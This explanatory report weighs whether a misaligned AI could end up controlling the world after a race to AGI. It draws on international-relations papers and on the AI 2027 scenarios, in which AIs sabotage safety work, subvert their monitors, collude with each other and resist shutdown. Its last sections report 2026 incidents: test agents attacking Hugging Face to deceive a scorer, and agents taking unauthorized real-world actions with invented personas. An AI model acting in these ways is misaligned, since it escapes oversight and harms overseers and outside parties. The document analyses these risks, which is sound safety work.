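# Could a misaligned AI, rather than a state or company, win the race to AGI?

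## The claim and the race it is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Some of the world's largest companies are trying to build it, and the United States government wants Americans to have it before China does. Commentators usually ask which company or country will build it first. But in August 2025 the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* that some scientists fear the winner might be "neither the U.S. nor China, but rogue AI itself", and that its victory would end human civilization.

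Perrigo was summarizing, and he named no scientist who holds this view. The reasoning he gave was that researchers cannot say whether machines smarter than people would be friendly or hostile, that such a machine might escape human control, and that people might be unable to stop it if it then sought oxygen, electricity and carbon for its own purposes. He also described a role-playing exercise, Intelligence Rising, that ended in human extinction, but its designers had built the danger into the rules, so the ending is not evidence that the fear is justified.

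Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, make the fullest recent case for the claim. Writing for scholars of international relations, they argue that a country racing for AGI or something beyond it runs three dangers. First, it may be overtaken, since at most one party can win and nothing guarantees that this will be the United States. Second, it may cause a war. Racing speeds up the automation of weapons and leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis, and because nobody can count AI capability the way spies count missiles, both sides may expect to win a fight. A state that sees its rival about to pull far ahead also has a motive to strike first, although they doubt that either nuclear power would readily do so. Both dangers are familiar from earlier arms races. The third, which they consider new, is that people lose control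 of the AI itself.

They describe this last danger in the vocabulary of their field, international relations. Scholars there call the world of states an "anarchy", meaning that no authority stands above the states, not that everything is in disorder. A state with a large enough lead in AI could end that condition and place itself at the top. They add that an AI that escaped control "might itself become the hierarch". On this account, the AI would occupy the position that each government hopes to take or fears its rival will take, which gives the idea of an AI "winning" a more definite meaning than it has in Perrigo's article.

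Rendall and colleagues call none of their scenarios a foregone conclusion. They cite Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI systems pose a large threat to human survival or that they pose none. The paper's case rests heavily on the size of the potential loss, which is why they think even someone who considers the danger improbable would be foolish to ignore it. It synthesizes other people's arguments and contains no new experiments, so its strength depends on the work it draws on.

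### The terms

Writers define AGI differently. Perrigo defines it as AI that can do almost any task better, cheaper and faster than a person, while Rendall and colleagues compare it with the most competent humans. A few researchers use looser tests and maintain that AGI already exists. Forecasts vary with the definition. In a 2023 survey that the paper cites, 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many forecasters have since moved their estimates to within a decade.

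*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than any human, or all humans together, at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. The word also has a recent political use. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that artificial intelligence should be called "Super Intelligence", according to The Jakarta Post's *Super Intelligence, anarchy, and the next Cold War* (2026); China's foreign ministry replied that it respected the change but signalled no plan to adopt it. An American official who speaks of Super Intelligence may therefore just mean an ordinary chatbot. This report uses the word in its technical sense.

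An *intelligence explosion* is very fast progress caused by AI systems improving AI systems. Engineers use an AI to help design its successor, the successor is better at design work, and each round takes less time than the one before. The loop could run through better algorithms, better chips, or faster chip production, and success in any of these would attract more investment. Perrigo describes the simplest version of the hope, in which a company with one AI as good as a human software engineer could run a million copies and make a decade's progress overnight. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production, which take time no matter how much thinking goes into them.

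The race is nominally to AGI, but an AI that only matches a capable person is not an obvious threat to a state with an army, though large numbers of copies might make up some of the difference. Rendall and colleagues' argument is mostly about superintelligence, and the prospect of an intelligence explosion makes the step from AGI to superintelligence look short. If that step takes decades, governments will have time to adapt, and the claim becomes much less urgent.

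A *misaligned AI* is one whose behaviour serves aims, not necessarily malicious ones, that its developers and users did not intend. Developers train modern systems partly by rewarding the behaviour they want, regardless of the goal behind it. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training and different behaviour afterwards. A *rogue AI* is a misaligned AI that acts outside human control and resists being corrected. Misalignment is already common, but rogue AI in the full sense would be much worse. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened a professor with blackmail in February 2023, it was behaving in a way that Microsoft had not intended, but it carried out none of its threats and the company soon restricted it.

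### The human racers and what they want

The companies are the easiest racers to identify. Perrigo lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which were together investing hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres when he wrote. Spending has grown since, and the Jakarta Post puts this year's AI spending by seven large American technology companies above $700 billion, more than any country except the United States spends on its military. The companies are competing for a large share of a world economy of over $100 trillion, much of which AGI might automate. Optimists also expect AGI to cure diseases and speed up the move to clean energy.

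Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, an opinion article hostile to the policy, traces the American government's stated aims through two documents. One is the AI Action Plan of July 2025, whose coordinator, David Sacks, said that the country must win the race to remain the leading economic and military power. The other is an executive order of that November, which likened the task to the Manhattan Project. Mint's *America versus China* quotes Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI wins" in September 2026, during the weeks when several heads of AI companies were asking for a slower pace. Officials told Perrigo that AGI would greatly strengthen surveillance, weapons research and cyberattacks. The first nation to have it might even be able to disable a rival's nuclear arsenal, which would give it what writers on the subject call a *decisive strategic advantage*, a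 lead large enough to overcome all opposition. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this because he thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence.

Whether China is in the same race is much less certain. Its State Council announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and Chinese companies compete hard on price and usefulness. But Rendall and colleagues do not find the secrecy or technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they do not think China is talking or acting, at least in public, like a country trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of such a race almost entirely to people and organizations associated with the United States. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Mark Zuckerberg warned senators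 in 2018 that limits on facial recognition would let Chinese firms get ahead, and that Alexandr Wang of Scale AI took out a full-page ad in The Washington Post in January 2025 to tell Trump that America must win "the AI War".

These two accounts are not independent, since Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article. A government's public restraint is also weak evidence of what it does in secret. Even so, if China is not racing for superintelligence, part of the pressure on American developers comes from a mistaken belief that it is. American companies would still put pressure on one another.

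People also disagree about whether "race" is the right word. Gulf News' *Who controls AI rules* reports that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to most of the contestants, calls the contest an "infinite game" with no dramatic finishing line. Huang has a commercial interest in a contest that never ends, but he may still be right that nobody will be able to say exactly when somebody won.

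### Where the idea comes from

The idea that machines might take over is about as old as the computer. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that we should at some stage "have to expect the machines to take control". The statistician I. J. Good explained how machines might become so capable. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that later writers usually date to 1965, began by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design still better ones, leading to an intelligence explosion. It would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".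 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, added competition to the argument. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, held that progress would continue even if every government were in "deadly fear" of the result, because the economic and military advantage was so great that a country which banned the technology would only ensure that someone else got it first. He added that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able, so competition would favour more dangerous designs. (Perrigo credits Vinge with the line about an intelligence explosion, but Vinge was quoting Good.) Vinge's evidence that a superior machine would not remain a tool was an analogy with how humans treat rabbits and chimpanzees, and much of the later literature tries to find a stronger argument. Good later changed his mind about the benefits of building an ultraintelligent machine.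 James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, quotes a biographical note he found that Good wrote in 1998. In it, Good suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction", since international competition meant that "we cannot prevent the machines from taking over".

### Five claims in one

The sentence Perrigo reported is easier to judge as five separate claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

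1. An AI can have aims of its own.
2. Those aims would conflict with ours.
3. An AI could prevail over the people, companies and states that opposed it.
4. Racing makes this outcome likelier.
5. States and companies should therefore stop treating the race as one they can win.

An AI victory requires all of the first three, which makes it less likely than one might expect. Suppose a reader gives even odds that an AI will have aims of its own, even odds that those aims would conflict with ours, and even odds that an AI in conflict with us would prevail. The chance of an AI victory is then one in eight. It would be much higher for a reader who is nearly sure of all three, and close to zero for one who thinks any of them is close to impossible. One in eight is still alarming if we stand to lose everything, which is why Rendall and colleagues can argue from a danger that they admit is uncertain.

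Some people accept only some of these claims. Dean Ball, who worked on the AI Action Plan in the White House, told Perrigo that most of the administration considered an intelligence explosion overblown and unlikely. Without one, it is hard to see how an AI would win. Mint objects instead that capability does not confer power, and that humans can still determine what an AI is allowed to decide. That is true of any system people can switch off, but it doesn't settle what would happen with one they can't.

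Disagreement is widest over what to recommend. Vinge thought the machines were dangerous and blamed competition for it, but concluded that nobody could stop the process, only influence how it began. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, told Perrigo that the possibility of dramatic misalignment should be taken "extremely seriously", and that he saw no contradiction between safety and a vigorous effort to win. Leopold Aschenbrenner went further in a 2024 essay, arguing that misalignment is a reason to race because a country with a healthy lead could use part of it for extra safety work at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would do nothing as it fell behind and that Washington would use its lead for safety, though they see little sign that Washington is interested in doing so. The research organization RAND also declines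 to choose between safety and winning. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes its proposed strategy as keeping options open, with geopolitical advantage for the United States and humanity's survival "with agency" as joint goals.

In *The Race to What*, Bauschard (2026) asks why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy, alliances and every other source of national strength. All of these positions have to answer that question, and it matters more the more decisive they expect AI to be. Sullivan and Aschenbrenner would presumably reply that safety work is meant to secure that control, in which case the dispute is about whether anyone can do the work in time while racing.

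Someone who thinks that machines will never have aims of their own may still accept the recommendation against racing, because the two older dangers that Rendall and colleagues describe, being overtaken and provoking a war between nuclear powers, can arise from human ambitions alone.

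## What would count as an AI winning

People who talk about an AI winning may be picturing very different outcomes, such as one where machines have killed everyone or one where people live comfortably but are no longer in charge. The phrase could even describe a country that has beaten all its rivals, if its leaders no longer make the decisions.

The broadest term for these outcomes is *loss of control*, which means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down the AI systems that matter. An *AI takeover* is a loss of control that AI systems cause by acting to gain power, whether through force, deceit or ordinary politics. *Gradual disempowerment* is a loss of control that happens piecemeal, as people hand over work and decisions until they cannot take them back. The paper that named it, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), argues that it can happen without any AI plotting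 it. In its account, economies and governments serve people partly because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI does more of this work, the need for people shrinks, and so does the influence that came with it. Each step may make sense to whoever takes it, since a firm that keeps its human managers may lose business to one that doesn't.

Three questions help to tell the outcomes apart: who can still reverse decisions, whether any AI sought the result, and whether anyone benefits. The first is the hardest to answer from outside. A minister who approves every recommendation because it is good still has control if she can refuse the next one. If the ministry and the army would ignore her refusal, she has lost control, even though her working day looks the same. An AI benefits, in the sense used here, if the outcome serves its aims, whether or not it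 can enjoy anything.

| Outcome | Who can still reverse decisions? | Did an AI seek it? | Who benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover that leaves people alive | The AI | Yes | The AI, and people as far as it allows |
| Takeover that ends in extinction | The AI | It sought control; the deaths may be a side effect | The AI |
| Gradual disempowerment | Nobody, or nobody acting alone | No | Some people for a time, perhaps nobody in the end |
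| Catastrophe that no AI survives | Human survivors, if there are any | Possibly | Nobody |
| State that wins on paper | Officials in form, the AI in practice | Possibly | The state's leaders for a time, and the AI if it has aims |

If an AI took over and left people alive, they might live pleasantly, and could be healthier and richer than they are now, but they would depend entirely on the AI continuing to allow it. Extinction would not necessarily be a more complete victory, because an AI that already controlled everything would gain only the room and materials that people were using. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison of AI to an engineer who bears ants no malice but floods their anthill to build a hydroelectric dam.

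A catastrophe could also leave no AI running, though this possibility gets less attention. Today's systems need people to run power stations, make chips and repair data centres, so an AI that released a deadly pandemic now would kill the workforce that keeps it running. The same would happen if a terrorist used an AI to make the pathogen, even if no AI was pursuing a goal of its own. An AI that planned well would avoid this by waiting until it no longer needed people.

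The paper victory is best understood as a stage, which can end with officials either taking decisions back or discovering that they can't. The second outcome is a takeover if an AI worked to bring it about, and gradual disempowerment in one government if the officials drifted into it.

### The race ending of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to describe an AI takeover step by step. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. The scenario follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, and splits into two endings, "Slowdown" and "Race". The team wrote the race ending first, as the continuation they found most plausible, and in it the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030.

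The Americans are ahead for most of the race. In mid-2026 China's DeepCent trails OpenBrain's best models by about six months. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of OpenBrain's Agent-2, and by August the gap has shrunk to two months. But OpenBrain has twice as much computing power as China's combined effort, and its AIs speed up its research 25-fold, compared with 10-fold at DeepCent, so China expects to fall behind again.

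In September OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks, but rewarded honesty only where somebody could check. Agent-4 ends up with a mix of drives to keep doing research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. It has almost no concern for people. The safety team finds signs that it is sabotaging their work, and a whistleblower tells the New York Times. In October a committee of officials and executives must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 inside the company. The evidence is circumstantial, DeepCent is only two months behind, and the committee votes 6–4 to continue.

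Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests instead of the company's. In November the Chinese leader, whose advisers have frightened him about misalignment, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. DeepCent is now three months behind, and OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" He agrees with them. The American lead, which is the measure the human racers are watching, has grown by a month since the vote, but over the same weeks the Americans have been losing control of their own AI.

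*AI 2027* puts the end of human control at about December 2027, which it describes as probably the last month in which people had "any plausible chance" of controlling their future. No coup or battle marks the date. Agent-5 is advising cabinet members and generals, most of whom talk to it for hours a day. It could perhaps seize power openly, but people could probably still switch it off, and they still have nuclear weapons and greater physical strength. Agent-5 therefore lobbies, trades favours and slants its advice. According to a footnote in the print edition, it values reliability far above speed because it would lose almost nothing by waiting a few years but might lose everything in a failed coup.

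December is a debatable date for the AI's win if the test is who can still reverse decisions. In October, two changed votes would have stopped Agent-4. In December, officials can still cut the power, but Agent-5 supplies the evidence they would use to decide whether to do so, and it makes sure that nothing alarming reaches them. By mid-2028 it has thoroughly subverted the systems that monitor it, and by 2029 everyone knows that people would lose a fight. People who at first had no apparent reason to refuse can no longer do so, and the story leaves some doubt about when that became permanent.

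Only DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, understands what is happening. It is also misaligned, and early in 2028 it recognizes that Agent-5 is doing what it would do in the same position. Their aims differ, but they agree to support each other's interests against the humans. Agent-5 tells the American military that China is building terrible new weapons, the Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about the United States, and both governments hand factories and weapons over to AI management to keep up.

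In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace in which a new system, Consensus-1, will replace both of them. Consensus-1 embodies a bargain between the two misaligned AIs, though it is supposedly designed to want America, China and everybody else to flourish. Neither AI has to trust the other, because the replacement happens gradually on both sides under inspection. If one side cheats when the job is 30% done, it has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the new system as well as all of its opponent's. This works only if the AIs have learned to build a successor that reliably does what they intend, which their human makers failed to do.

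Agent-5 is far more capable than DeepCent-2 and has more computing power, so it is not obvious why it would share. AI 2027 explains that the AIs did not want to have to fight each other. DeepCent-2 might also have been able to expose Agent-5 to the humans, which would give it leverage. Even so, the scenario requires two alien minds with different aims to reach an agreement that two human governments failed to reach a few months earlier, even though one of them was asking for it.

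This story includes three of the five outcomes. In 2028 the United States appears to be winning. In 2029 the takeover is complete, but people are still alive, with cures for most diseases, a luxurious income for all and leaders who lead in appearance only. Most people conclude that somebody solved the alignment problem. In mid-2030, when the remaining humans are in the way of the growing robot economy, Consensus-1 kills them with biological weapons. Daily life in 2029 would not have revealed that the last stage was coming or that an AI had arranged the earlier ones, and it would have looked much the same under gradual disempowerment.

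### How much weight the scenario can bear

The introduction to the print edition of AI 2027 says that "much of this is guesswork" and compares predicting a superhuman AI's strategy to guessing the moves of a much better chess player. The scenario drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, which probably removed some mistakes but could not test whether the later stages are realistic. AI 2027 also calls it plausible that the crucial advances of 2027 would happen up to five times faster or slower than in the story.

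One of them, Eli Lifland, described the method in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). The team tried to get the main features right, then filled in details it knew were individually unlikely. Lifland recalled putting the probability that AIs would develop the particular aims in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%. He also said that a story feels more pressing and is more compelling to read than an abstract argument. That is a reason for caution, because every added detail makes a story easier to believe but less likely to come true.

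Lifland thinks the killing depends much less on such details. In his view, once everyone defers to misaligned AIs that run everything, a bad end is "overdetermined", and the bioweapon is just one way it could happen. The story's plausibility therefore depends mainly on the earlier steps, in which the AIs become misaligned, escape detection and gain everyone's trust.

The forecast dates have changed since publication. In July 2025, the authors added a year and a half to their median forecast for when an AI could replace the best programmers. A note they added that November explains that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Newspapers then reported on further changes, with what AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* calls substantial errors. A delay alone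 has little effect on the argument about who would win, because the order of events depends more on how quickly AI improves once it can do AI research than on when that begins.

Kokotajlo has conceded a more interesting flaw, this one in the slowdown ending. In it, the committee votes the other way, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, and Agent-4 lets it happen. He now thinks Agent-4 would probably have found a way to resist. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores that possibility in a new scenario, with three American companies close together in the lead instead of one. Its Agent-4 sees the shutdown coming and lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. Later it posts its own weights online and offers its services to dozens of governments that fear American domination. More than a dozen refuse American inspections and start using it. But even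 with these hosts and the Chinese AI as an ally, Agent-4 puts their chance of a takeover at only 10%, and it settles for a deal.

Jon Lindsay, who studies cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech, rejects all such scenarios. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), he calls AI 2027 "speculative science fiction" and says its extrapolations look precise but rest on dubious assumptions. He adds that AI companies and defence contractors both profit from talk of imminent superintelligence, and puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero.

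The label is fair enough, and the authors could accept most of it. A scenario can show where a chain of events needs a lucky or unlikely link, such as the bargain between the two AIs, but it is not evidence that those events will happen. Lindsay's near-zero estimate also has little support, because it depends on large claims about intelligence and human judgement that he admits he has no room to defend in a short article. His more serious objection is that computers don't care about anything. He argues that war is a contest between people who are willing to kill and die for something, and that an AI has nothing at stake. If he is right, an AI could do great damage but could hardly be said to win.

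### Whether "winning" is the right word

No AI can win the race to AGI, because an AI is what the winner builds. In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-4 does not exist until September of that year, and it never tries to reach AGI before anyone else. Entrants in a race also ordinarily want the same prize, but Agent-4 does not want what the companies and governments want. It has no interest in profit or national greatness, and would be content to run experiments forever. It shares with its human rivals only a need for chips, factories and freedom from interference.

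An AI could therefore win only a second contest, over who controls the world once AGI exists. A party can win that contest even if it entered the first as someone else's instrument. In 1447 Milan hired the mercenary captain Francesco Sforza to fight Venice. He was Milan's instrument rather than a rival to either city, but in 1450 he made himself Duke of Milan. Sforza plainly had ambitions of his own, and the comparison assumes that an AI could have them too, which is disputed.

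The second contest can have more than one winner. In AI 2027, two AIs share the victory. In the later scenario, the Chinese AI gets half of outer space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and an American AI called Elara-3 holds the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. Humans keep the Earth and settle other galaxies under a world government led by the United States. The Chinese leadership, whose AI had briefly put it ahead of the Americans, learns too late that the AI has betrayed it. It is hard to say who won, because people are alive and control their own affairs with help from an AI that serves them, but they can never recover the other three-quarters of outer space. Kokotajlo himself found the story "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic".

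People could also end up in control. According to a footnote to the race ending, Agent-4 and its Chinese counterpart shape everything that comes after them, while in the slowdown ending the oversight committee has that role. A dictatorship run by people through obedient AI would fail many of the same tests of who can reverse what, although no AI would have won.

Only the two takeovers strictly require an AI that competes. In both, one or more AIs must pursue their own aims and overcome opposition, which would take something like a decisive strategic advantage. Gradual disempowerment requires only that institutions stop depending on people. The catastrophe requires a dangerous capability that the wrong people control or that nobody controls. A state can nominally win either because its AI manoeuvred to take over the decisions or because its officials stopped making them. A proof that AI can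 never have aims would therefore rule out the takeovers but leave the other outcomes possible. Rendall and colleagues' warning about a race that "all humanity could lose" covers all five outcomes, unlike their suggestion that an AI might end up on top.

Even Lindsay has a related worry. His list of the real dangers of military AI includes officers and policymakers who depend on it so heavily that they can no longer think for themselves.

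## Whether an AI can be a competitor at all

An AI could take over only if it had aims of its own, and Lindsay doubts that any computer can have them. Whether he is right depends on what it takes to have an aim.

A competitor needs an aim that stays fixed while circumstances change. William James illustrated this in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) by comparing Romeo with iron filings. If someone slides a card between the filings and a magnet, the filings stay pressed against the card. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds another way to reach her. Knowing what Romeo wants therefore helps predict what he will do, whereas physics is enough to predict how the filings will move.

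A competitor also has to plan, which means taking steps now because of what they will make possible later, and its parts have to work together often enough for it to act as one party. A company can do all this, and an army sometimes can. How much a competitor needs of each quality depends on the contest. A chess program's aim has to last for one game, while an AI that took control of a country would need an aim that lasted for months or years, through many changes of task and probably through its own replacement by newer versions.

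An AI does not have to be conscious to be a competitor. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that we may credit a system with beliefs and desires whenever doing so predicts its behaviour well, whatever it is made of. Someone playing against a chess program will predict its moves far better by thinking "it wants to trade queens" than by trying to follow its arithmetic. In this sense, saying that an AI wants or believes something is a prediction about what it will do.

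*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI risk and found that a considerable proportion tied loss of control to consciousness, sentience or something similar. One paper predicted that an AI would develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality. The reviewers rightly object that these papers mostly take machine consciousness for granted, but the argument about competition doesn't depend on it, since a corporation can ruin its rivals without having feelings. One of the reviewed papers, by Leggett, suggests that in the corporate market, whose single goal is return on capital, we have already built a machine that controls people better than any human could.

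Lindsay could answer that people supply a corporation's goals and the rules of chess supply a chess program's goal, while war and politics have no such rules. That distinction is fair, but observation can still settle whether a trained AI keeps a goal in a messy situation that nobody laid out for it.

### Where an AI's aims might come from

Early language models were trained only to predict text. Developers now also train models by trial and error on long tasks. For example, a model attempts a programming problem, a checking program marks the result, and training strengthens whatever led to a good mark. Nobody writes a goal into the model, but a model that stops early, or loses track by step 200 of what it was doing at step 1, gets fewer good marks. Training therefore favours persistence in getting good marks, which are only a stand-in for what the developers want.

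Companies also have a commercial reason to build AI that pursues goals on its own. An assistant that accepts a goal and finishes the job saves its user more work than one that needs an instruction at every step, so companies compete to sell "agents", AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. An agent that can work for longer and with more freedom is a better product, unless it does something its owner regrets.

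Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, described a further route in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection can act, with or without genes, on any population whose members differ, whose successors resemble their predecessors, and in which some variants leave more successors than others. AI systems meet all three conditions. Developers produce many versions and build new ones out of old ones, and firms copy the versions that do best in the market. Hendrycks argues that companies and armies under competitive pressure will keep choosing systems that take over human roles, and that traits such as deceiving others and gaining power will spread because they help the systems that have them. This could happen without anyone designing or wanting a power-seeking AI.

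The obvious reply is that people do the selecting, as they did when they bred wolves into dogs, and customers who dislike treachery should favour trustworthy products. Hendrycks's argument holds only if competition is too fierce for buyers to be choosy, or if deception is good enough that they don't notice it. Both are possible, but he argues by analogy and doesn't measure how fast selection under these conditions would work or how strong it is compared with deliberate breeding for obedience.

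These arguments make goal-directed AI very likely. They give weaker support to the claim that the goals will be the AI's own, because customers pay for agents that work tirelessly at what their users ask for.

### Tools, roles and crowds

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the picture of AI as a rival species. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI is a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet, and a tool people can and should keep under control. They expect AI to change the world over decades, because organizations take a long time to adopt new tools, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. During that time, they say, the usual methods of controlling dangerous technology will apply, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access.

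"AI as Normal Technology" also argues against the scenario in which an AI destroys the world in order to make paperclips. It argues that an AI would have to behave well in unimportant jobs before anyone gave it important ones. Suppose a robot was sent to a shop to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, and it ignored the traffic laws or stole the paperclips. Its makers would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone gave a robot enough power to destroy the world.

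This is a good argument about products, but it works less well for a system that behaves properly while the stakes are low. It also largely leaves out the AI companies' own laboratories, where a new model can start work before any customer or regulator has seen it. Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed their disagreement with the other side in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which they wrote with members of the AI 2027 team. Both sides agreed that alignment is unsolved and that a strong form of AGI, if built and deployed soon, would not be a normal technology. They still disagree mainly about whether anyone is about to build it.

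Another objection is that a language model may play characters rather than pursue aims of its own. It learned from an enormous range of human writing and can write in the voice of a nurse, a pirate or a murderer. Its apparent aims change with its instructions. Its training data also includes a lot of science fiction about rogue AI, so a model that behaves like one may just be playing a familiar part. Murray Shanahan and colleagues developed this view in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), but they also noted that a model that is only playing a character with an instinct for survival can do real damage if it has access to email and a bank account.

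The role-playing view raises serious doubt about whether the aims would last. Hopman and colleagues (2026) varied the instructions and surroundings of AI agents to see when they would scheme, meaning covertly pursue goals that their users had not given them. In realistic settings the agents rarely did, even with a strong incentive. Instructions written to encourage goal-directedness could make scheming common, but in some cases removing a single tool eliminated most of it. Aims that change so easily are a poor basis for a campaign to take over the world. However, these results date from March, and some of the agents that caused trouble that summer were based on much more persistent models.

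It is also unclear who the competitor would be. A company may run thousands of copies of a model at once, each with its own task and memory, while its rivals do the same with different models. Two copies of one model could work for opposite sides in a lawsuit. Rendall and colleagues point out that AIs able to copy themselves could come to outnumber people, but their numbers would be an advantage only if they acted together.

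States have the same difficulty. China has over a billion people, many of whom disagree with one another, and we still speak of what China wants. Copies of a model have more in common than citizens do, because they had the same training and tend to respond to a given situation in the same way, even if they never communicate. That makes joint action easier but doesn't guarantee it, since what each copy is trying to do also depends on the task it has received.

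Bareis and colleagues raise the broadest objection, that writers in this field assume their conclusion. They trace the habit of treating AI as a competitor from the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for a person, through chess and Go to a current test named Humanity's Last Exam. Writers then infer general capability from success in such closed games, and move from discussing AI to discussing AGI without explaining how one becomes the other. Almost all the papers present AI as an autonomous agent whose abilities simply grow, with hardly any mention of the chips, data centres, investors and governments that growth would require. The reviewers conclude that the threat is closer to a "wishful worry", a problem it would be nice to have compared with our actual ones, than to a priority for policymakers.

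Their sample limits what this can show, because they searched only two academic databases for peer-reviewed work, in September 2024, and they acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. They also fault some authors for invoking consciousness and others for defining AI by what it can do, although the second approach is the natural way to avoid the first. Leonard Dung, one of the authors they criticize for this, also co-wrote the paper by Rendall and colleagues. Finding that someone failed to defend an assumption doesn't show that the assumption is false. Still, the complaint about missing machinery is sound, because an AI that depends on a data center somebody else owns and can switch off is in a weak position, however clever its plans.

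### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit known flaws in software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a particular flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. The designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be beaten this way, though nobody intended to set impossible tasks. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately. Within a week, hundreds of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

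OpenAI invited in two investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had made contact with one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. About 95% were copies of a research model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent" and never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

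The agents had found a way to produce correct flags within hours. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would examine their records and fail anyone who had cheated. So they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up such a scorer, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had.

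The agents' behavior looked much more like Romeo's than like the filings'. When they met an obstacle, or thought they had, they tried one way around it after another. They also planned. One agent took over the cheating research from another that had the same task but a smaller budget, and then handed out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. Projects passed from agent to agent and continued after the agents that had started them were gone.

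The agents were less impressive as a single party. They invented rules for claiming jobs and vetoing one another's plans, but one announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. Another complained that someone "reckless or malign" had overwritten its work. After one agent impersonated another by mistake, several began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least one refused to take part in the attack. The copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, quotes the agent calling the activity malicious in its reasoning. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board when the attack took off soon joined in.

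Many readers were struck that some agents risked failing their own tasks so that the others could learn something. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, who called this "rational sacrifice", and David Rein of METR, who thought OpenAI had a "complex mini-society of AIs" living in its systems. Such descriptions may be too generous. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. They found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. Because it was one of the two models under investigation, they also could not rule out that it had lied to them.

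### Other incidents in 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in the same month. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI staff gave seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network, across 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which was used in 43 runs, took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by one agent.

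That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve it, and when someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left for them.

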